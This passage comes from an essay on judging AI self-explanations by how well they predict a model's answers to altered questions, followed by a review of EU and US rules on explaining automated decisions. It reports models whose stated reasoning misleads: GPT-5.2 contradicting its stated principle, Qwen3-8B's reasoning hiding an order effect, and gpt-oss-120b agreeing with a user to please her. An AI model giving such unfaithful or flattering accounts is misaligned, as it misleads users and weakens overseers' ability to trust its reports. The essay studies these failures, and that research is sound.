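Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison. Their predictors were language models, which saw a question, the answer to it and a slightly different question, and predicted the answer to the second question with and without the explanation. Nine extra points of accuracy mean more to a predictor that was already right 90% of the time than to one that was right 50% of the time, so the group divided the gain by the room for improvement:

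normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised gain is the share of a predictor's errors that explanations remove. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The measure becomes unstable when the predictor makes few errors without explanations. For example, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94% gives a normalised gain of −20%.

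The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, whose makers have since released newer models. The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee was likely to leave. The second question in each pair was usually about another real record that differed from the first in at most two entries, such as age and blood pressure. Using real records avoids inventing patients who could not exist, a common problem when researchers change one entry at a time.

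Each of the 18 models' explanations helped predict its answers, with normalised gains of 11% to 37% when averaged over five predictor models. The gain varied more by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas about traffic accidents.

The gains are limited partly because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a normalised gain of 78%, whereas the gain with explanations was 36%. Randomness therefore doesn't account for most of the remaining errors.

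Mayne and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the explanation comes from the model itself. They replaced the model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Family of the model | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
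| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better in every model family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the outsider's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Another capable model could use the question and answer to work out most of what the predictors learned, such as which symptoms usually matter for heart disease. This makes little difference to Kim's test, because a prediction is right or wrong whoever wrote the explanation. It matters more to people who read a self-explanation as a report of what happened inside the model.

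### A principle that lasted for one question

Averages also don't show that some explanations mislead predictors. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 15.1% for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

In one of the traffic dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Both choices kill the men, so they fit a preference for sparing women, but the second contradicts the stated principle. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

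Each model answered each question only once, so the result from a single pair could be due to chance. This pair still illustrates why an examiner should ask what-if questions. Nothing in the first explanation looks wrong, and a reader who understood it perfectly would be confident that GPT-5.2 would drive straight on again.

The other results don't support the idea that models' explanations mainly hide social biases, though this case might suggest it. When predicting income, explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in race, sex or age had no noticeable effect. Models may simply be bad at describing how they weigh the factors that matter most for the task.

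### What happened when people made the predictions

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* is one of the few recent studies in which people made the predictions. Twenty-eight volunteers read a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. No group repeated the task without explanations, so this small gain could come from practice or chance.

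Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of their written reasons show how an explanation can distract. One person read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and concluded from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

The wording of the follow-up question made far more difference than the explanation:

| How the follow-up differed | Example | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
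|---|---|---|---|
| Changed quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Added facts | The animal is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced word | "a car" becomes "a sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Challenged assumption | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by a language model | A new, related question | 53% | 53% |

People predicted GPT-4's answers well when a follow-up question changed a quantity, but did worse than a coin toss when it challenged an assumption, so a test's result depends on which kind of question it uses. Neither result is much evidence about the explanations, because some follow-ups are easy to predict when GPT-4's answer usually stays the same. Several participants wrote that they had expected it to be consistent.

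The study gave the same kind of task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger model's by about 15. These averages also include explanations by two other models. The study tracked how often the predictors made a guess at all, so part of the gain may come from explanations encouraging them to guess. But that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference from the 2 points that people gained.

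The two predictor models also tended to repeat GPT-4's first answer, but explanations made them less likely to do so, especially when that answer was wrong. In those cases, repetition fell by 20 to 30 percentage points on follow-ups that language models had written freely, and by 15 points or less on the others. Explanations didn't help people on the freely written follow-ups, so they may have contained clues that the predictor models used but people missed.

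### Quoted sentences, reasoning and summaries

The same two researchers, Hong and Roth, later compared self-explanations with feature weights in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). They had three small open models answer questions about short Wikipedia passages. For each answer, an attribution method found the sentence or word in the passage that most influenced it, and a template turned this into a plain statement. GPT-5 mini then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly right predictions.

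| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Short justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Influential text, rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Quoting an influential sentence was several times as useful for predicting the model's answers as the model's own justification. Rewriting the influential text in smoother prose removed most of the benefit. Single words were useless, although many explanation methods score text word by word.

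The reasoning may have worked so well because it contained notes on the passage. In one case, it included a note that the passage described an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5 mini used this to predict correctly that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded. Such a note would help predict any careful model, and Llama's reasoning did add 18.2 points on average for the other two models, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. As in the study by Mayne and colleagues, most of the gain was not specific to the model that wrote the explanation.

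Yes/no questions and short answers are easy to score, but people mostly ask language models for longer texts, which nobody can predict word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) breaks each explanation into separate points and checks how many of them hold for the model's output on a new input. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo explained that its summary of a news story should include the key event and a quotation, its summary of another story that had both should include them too.

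About 81% to 89% of the points held for news summaries, but only 51% to 59% for answers to patients' medical questions. When a language model did the checking, points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4 also held more often for summaries than for medical answers. With Llama 3.3 70B, they held more often for summaries only when the model explained itself before answering. When it explained itself afterwards, 66% of the points held in both tasks. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models describe their behaviour better when a task depends on a general skill than when it depends on knowledge. Medical answers depend on knowing, for example, that chest pain during exercise calls for different advice if the patient mentions a new supplement with a lot of caffeine.

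The high figure for summaries is weak evidence that the explanations help, because almost every summary includes the key event, and a reader could have predicted this without any explanation. The study has no comparison to show how much the explanations added. The medical figure is also doubtful, because GPT-4 Turbo broke the explanations into points, and human checkers found that it did this correctly for only 57% of the medical explanations, compared with 96% for summaries.

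### Testing explanations of odd behaviour

A model's sensible decisions are often easy to predict, and people are more likely to want an explanation when it does something strange. For *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore collected unexpected behaviour from prompts that were mostly real conversations with chatbots. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code in which a function, randomNum, takes two numbers named max and min. It usually said that the function would return values from 2 to 9, but the code returns values from 2 to 11.

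The group found causes by experiment, in four steps:

1. The model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. It edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and has the model answer each version another 30 times.
4. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

The names max and min led Gemma to make the mistake about the code in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed them a and b, without changing what the code did, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

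Each experiment provides a what-if question with a measured answer. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no real difference if the change was 15 points or less. They left out the cases in between. They also removed edits that changed several things at once or gave a different result when another agent repeated them. Repeating each prompt addresses a weakness of the traffic example, since a change from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30 is very unlikely to be chance.

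They used these questions to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about activations. Natural-language autoencoders describe the activations in words, and sparse autoencoders split them into features with short labels. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether an edit would change Gemma's behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with one of the tools.

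None of the tools helped. Opus 4.8 rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one 81.4% of the time without them and 80.8% to 81.2% with them. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 79.3% to 65.4% with the natural-language autoencoder. Members of the group had helped to develop two of the three tools, so they had no obvious reason to prefer this result.

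The tools' output often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 3 of the 479 cases where an edit changed the behaviour. Sometimes the output suggested the wrong cause. In a task about the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called xqc, which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

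These tools have helped in earlier tests where investigators had to find a secret habit that researchers had trained into a model. Such training tends to leave traces that stand out because they are unrelated to the current conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually visible in the prompt, so a tool has to show that it affected the answer.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what caused its answer. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, it wrote in its reasoning that *Phineas and Ferb* had been a big hit. It chose that show in all 30 answers when the show came first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 when the show came last. A reader who believed the reasoning would have expected the order to make no difference.

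### Can models learn to explain themselves better?

If we can score explanations by how well they predict a model's behaviour, we can also train models to raise the score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this mainly with gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B. In one version, they planted a hint in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. A second model read the first model's reasoning and predicted what its answer would have been without the hint. Training favoured reasoning that led the second model to predict correctly. The first model could follow the hint as long as its reasoning made this clear.

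In one example, a woman asked whether she had been wrong to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and said she thought she hadn't been. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and gave no sign that her opinion had determined its answer. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before.

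Training with hints raised the predictor's score by about 35 points. On one set of logic questions, the predictor had detected only 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases.

The gain was about 2 points with ordinary altered questions instead of hints. On two of the four tasks, even that gain came from more consistent answers rather than better explanations, because a predictor that saw only the model's answers improved as well. Training on hints didn't help with ordinary questions, and training on ordinary questions didn't help with hints. Training also barely helped with hints *against* an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. A high score on one kind of what-if question can therefore be a poor guide to scores on the others.

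Karvonen and colleagues used the results of their experiments to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no when asked whether a certain edit would change the model's own behaviour. Both became about as good at this as Opus 4.8, including on types of conversation that they hadn't trained on. But Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict the other as well as it predicted itself. This doesn't support the idea that models have special knowledge of themselves, although Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage in a different test.

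The group also trained models to write full explanations of why they had behaved as they did. Five other models, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, used the explanations to predict the effects of edits. Explanations written before training did not help the predictors. Those written after training helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse. The trained models had learned to name specific causes confidently, but those causes were often wrong. Relying on them did little harm to weak predictors, whose own guesses were poor, but led strong predictors to abandon good guesses.

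This seems to contradict Mayne and colleagues, who found that ordinary self-explanations helped in every model they tested. The results may differ because of the tasks. A patient record has only a few entries, and an explanation that mentions cholesterol gives a rule that applies to the next patient. In a long conversation, many things could have caused the model's answer, and the one that did may be as minor as a variable's name.

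### When the audience is another model

Language models were the audience in most of these experiments because they are cheap and can read thousands of explanations. Their scores show that an explanation contains information that helps to guess a model's answers, but not that a person would find that information or know what to do with it. For example, a language model might well make good use of the list of forty weights, which most people couldn't add up in their heads.

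Some researchers justify using models in place of people by pointing out that the two agree. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. But those people were judging what an explanation implied, which is largely reading comprehension. When the 28 volunteers and a language model both predicted GPT-4's yes/no answers, they agreed on only about 60% of them. That is close to what we should expect if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, if the model were right 75% of the time and people 63%, they would agree on about 57% of the questions.

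Testing explanations on models first could still save effort, but an explanation that doesn't help a model might still help people. How much an explanation helps depends on what its reader could already predict, and Opus 4.8 can often work out the cause of a mistake from the conversation alone. A loan applicant might learn a lot from the same explanation. She might also be misled more easily, because she has less knowledge that could make her doubt a mistake stated confidently.

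The patient records would suit an experiment with people because each is only a few lines long. One group could predict a model's answers without explanations, another with the model's own explanations, and a third with explanations from a different model that had given the same answers. If the second and third groups did equally well and both beat the first, the explanations would have taught people something useful about heart disease, or about how models in general assess it, but nothing specific to this model.

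## Could such a test become a legal or regulatory standard?

Kim suggests that regulators could set a minimum score on the grasp-ability test for explanations in each field. Nobody could work out the right minimum without knowing the context. Kim compares such a minimum to the 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance, a convention that scientists find useful.

The comparison with the 0.05 cutoff is only partly reassuring. If there is no real effect, a result will pass that cutoff by chance one time in twenty. The meaning of an 80% grasp-ability score isn't fixed in this way, because it depends on the questions, the audience, and what the audience would have guessed without an explanation. A regulator would have to standardise all of these before the score meant much. However, the law already requires understandable explanations in some cases, so regulators would have existing rules to build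 on.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found that she couldn't be relied on to make the monthly payments.

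The company argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. An Austrian court ruled against it in 2019, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, so CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the second court thought CK should get the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

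The second court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation has to let her understand which of her personal data the company used. The Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

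This last point is close to Kim's counterfactual condition, but the ruling permits such an explanation without requiring it. The words "actually applied" resemble the accuracy condition. The company must also explain any difference between the actual result and the one it sent to CK. The ruling has no equivalent of the no-luck condition, because it doesn't require anyone to question CK after she reads the explanation.

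The Court's reasoning still supports Kim's general approach. The Court held that the right to contest automated decisions can't fully protect people unless they first understand the reasons for those decisions. A test would also have shown that the company's first reply was misleading. If an examiner had shown the reply to readers and asked whether the assessment would find CK creditworthy, they would probably have wrongly said yes.

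### Article 86 and its two dates

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask the organisation that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act. It applies when a decision that relies on one of them significantly affects someone who believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right could cover a loan officer's decision made with a model's help.

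Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, takes this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR's right does. BEUC wants guidelines to ensure that explanations let people recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it. It fears that without them the right to an explanation could become a formality. None of its four main recommendations involves checking whether people understand the explanations they receive.

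It is also not entirely clear when the right begins. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, including those used for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 wasn't postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply yet.

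Another clause in the amendment may matter more, because it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if they significantly change the system's design from that date on. Read literally, this would leave today's credit models outside Article 86 until somebody redesigns them. A court might read it differently, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

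The same amendment suggests that EU lawmakers are reluctant to require a measured level of understanding. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, companies originally had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, but now they only have to support its development and needn't guarantee any particular level for any individual. The EU justified the change partly by the burden on smaller companies. Lawmakers who won't require a set level of knowledge from a bank's employees seem unlikely to require a test score from its rejected customers, although a test of one letter would be a much narrower demand.

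### The NIST principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers guidance that comes closer to Kim's wording but isn't law. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, completed a set of principles that NIST had published as a draft in 2020. JD Supra summarised the draft as follows:

- Systems should give evidence or reasons for all their outputs.
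- Explanations should be meaningful or understandable to individual users.
- Explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced its output.
- Systems should operate only under the conditions for which they were designed.

The second principle, "meaningful", has the same aim as Kim's counterfactual condition, and the third, "explanation accuracy", closely matches the accuracy condition. In the draft's abstract, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) agree with Kim that no single explanation suits everyone. But the principles don't set a minimum score for judging whether an explanation is meaningful enough.

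### Explaining a refusal without opening the model

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a kind of explanation that companies could give without revealing how their models work. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. The general form is:

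The score was *p* because certain facts had the values *v*. If they had been *v′* and everything else had stayed the same, the score would have been *p′*.

The counterfactual describes only how the result depends on facts about the applicant, not how the model works internally. Wachter and colleagues argue that this can help her understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They propose that companies give such explanations for approvals as well as refusals, whether or not a person took part in the decision. In 2017 they thought the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, but the Court of Justice has since rejected that view.

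This idea of counterfactual explanation comes from philosophical theories of knowledge. A fact can explain someone's belief if the person would have given up the belief had the fact been different. For example, if someone trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn, her star sign explains the trust, even though it is no evidence of her character. Similarly, a counterfactual about income can correctly explain a bank's loan decision even if the bank's model wrongly predicts who will repay.

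The Court's remark about different data suggests that a counterfactual can satisfy the GDPR. But a single counterfactual would do poorly on Kim's test because it leaves most other what-if questions unanswered, as it did for April, the rejected job applicant. Wachter and colleagues recognise part of this problem and recommend giving several counterfactuals in many cases, and sometimes combining changes, such as a new income with a new career.

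Applicants may also read too much into a counterfactual. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that interpretations that seem natural can be false for a complex model. An applicant told that £45,000 would have been enough might assume that £50,000 would be too. The paper proposes that each explanation come with a card giving an interpretation that holds for the model in question.

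All these rules and proposals concern what a company gives a person. A bank can comply by sending the right kind of letter, even if no reader can use it. Kim's test measures what the reader can do after reading the letter, and a low score counts against the letter rather than the reader.

A court could use such a test without new legislation. If a bank and an applicant disagreed about whether the bank's explanation was intelligible, either side could present results from people who had read the same letter and answered what-if questions about it. The judge could weigh those results with the other evidence and would not need a pass mark set in advance. A compulsory minimum score would be much harder to design.

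### Whose understanding counts?

Speith and colleagues criticise the phrase "sufficient understanding" in the original proposal for the AI Act, because what is sufficient depends on who needs to understand the system and why. An applicant and an auditor would need different tests. Even among applicants, each person has a right to an explanation, but a bank can hardly test whether everyone it refuses has understood theirs.

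The practical alternative is to test each type of letter on a panel of people like those who will receive it. A high overall pass rate could still hide poor understanding in one group. Suppose 180 of 200 panel members are fluent in the letter's language and 95% of them pass, while only 9 of the other 20 do. The overall pass rate is 90%, although most of the less fluent readers failed. A regulator could set a separate minimum pass rate for such groups. The GDPR already requires particular care with information addressed to children.

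Passing a panel test wouldn't prove that CK herself understood her letter, so she would still need a way to ask for a better explanation. But a panel would at least test the letter on people like her, instead of leaving the company to judge its own writing.

### Who writes the questions?

A bank that wrote its own test could leave out awkward subjects, and applicants might ask questions that nobody could answer by running the model. A regulator could avoid both problems by keeping a large set of questions for each field.

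The regulator would also need the model's outputs to mark the answers, and companies may object that their models are trade secrets. In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union responded to a similar objection by ruling that a company must give information it considers secret to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority could likewise mark a test's answers without publishing the model, though the ruling doesn't discuss running a model on altered applications.

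Many applicants also want to know whether the bank was entitled to use a certain factor, such as a postcode. What-if questions can't answer this, because no run of the model can show it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that in consumer matters such as credit scoring, only "justifiable AI" can fulfil the promise of a right to explanation. A correct what-if answer still gives an applicant something specific to challenge, unlike a vague letter.

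### Where should the pass mark be?

A regulator would need to compare readers' scores with those of people who hadn't seen the explanation, and set a minimum gain as well as a minimum score.

Regulators could also compare a model's explanations with those people give. In their draft for NIST, Phillips and colleagues assessed how well people's explanations met the four principles. A regulator could ask applicants what-if questions after a loan officer explained a decision the officer had made. If applicants got 70% of those right, it would be hard to justify demanding 95% for a model's decisions. A refused mortgage also warrants a stricter standard than a refused phone contract because the stakes are higher.

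Chance would also affect which letters meet the standard. Suppose at least 80% of a panel must pass the test after reading a letter, but only 75% of all applicants would. With a panel of 100, the letter would still have about a 15% chance of meeting the standard. A bank that tried ten panels and reported only the best would have about an 80% chance of success. Researchers can misuse the 0.05 cutoff in the same way by running many analyses and publishing only the one that falls below it. A single panel of 400 would reduce the letter's chance to about 1%. The regulator could also require banks to register every panel before testing begins.

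An arbitrary pass mark can still be useful. Speed limits are also conventions, and drivers are better off with a number than with a vague instruction about speed. With a published minimum, companies would know what to aim for and applicants could compare them. But the experiments so far give regulators little basis for choosing a minimum. People often gained only a few points from explanations, and almost every method in use might fail if the minimum were high.

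### What would testing cost?

The cost can be estimated roughly with invented but plausible figures. If 400 people read the letter and answer questions about it, another 400 answer the same questions without it, and each gets €15 an hour for 20 minutes' work, their pay comes to €4,000. That is 4 cents per refusal for a bank that refuses 100,000 applications a year, and €8 per refusal for a small lender that refuses 500. If they retrained their models every month and repeated the test each time, the costs would rise to 48 cents and €96. Writing the questions and running the model would cost extra.

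Smaller companies could share much of this expense. The phone operator in CK's case bought its credit assessments from Dun & Bradstreet, and one test of such a supplier's explanations might serve many of its customers. Regulators could also reduce the expense by requiring a new test only after a substantial change to the model or the letter.

Unclear explanations can also prolong disputes. CK won her first case in October 2019, and more than five years later the Court of Justice was still deciding what the company had to tell her.

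### Teaching the answers

A company that knows the questions can put the answers in its letter. Suppose a test has 20 two-option questions and a pass mark of 16, and the letter answers ten of them. A reader who remembers those ten answers and guesses the rest will pass 38% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a reader who guesses on every question. The first reader may still not understand how the facts in the file combine to produce a decision.

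The best protection is to draw the questions at random after the company submits its letter, and to score separately any that the letter already answers. The regulator should also control the mix of questions, or a company could raise its score by including many about yes-or-no features, which are easier, and few about income or debt.

Some teaching to the test would do no harm. If the test asks the questions that applicants most need answered, a letter that answers them all is good, even if its readers couldn't predict anything else. An applicant who only wants to know how much more she has to earn doesn't need to understand the whole model. A regulator should make some subjects, such as race, compulsory in every test so that companies can't answer only the convenient questions.

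Companies may also fear that customers who can predict the model will manipulate it. Wachter and colleagues list this risk among the reasons why companies resist disclosure, and explanations score well on Kim's test by helping people predict the model. The seriousness of the risk depends on what customers change. An applicant who pays off her debts because the model penalises them has become a safer borrower, but one who gets the loan by rewording her job title has exposed a weakness in the model.
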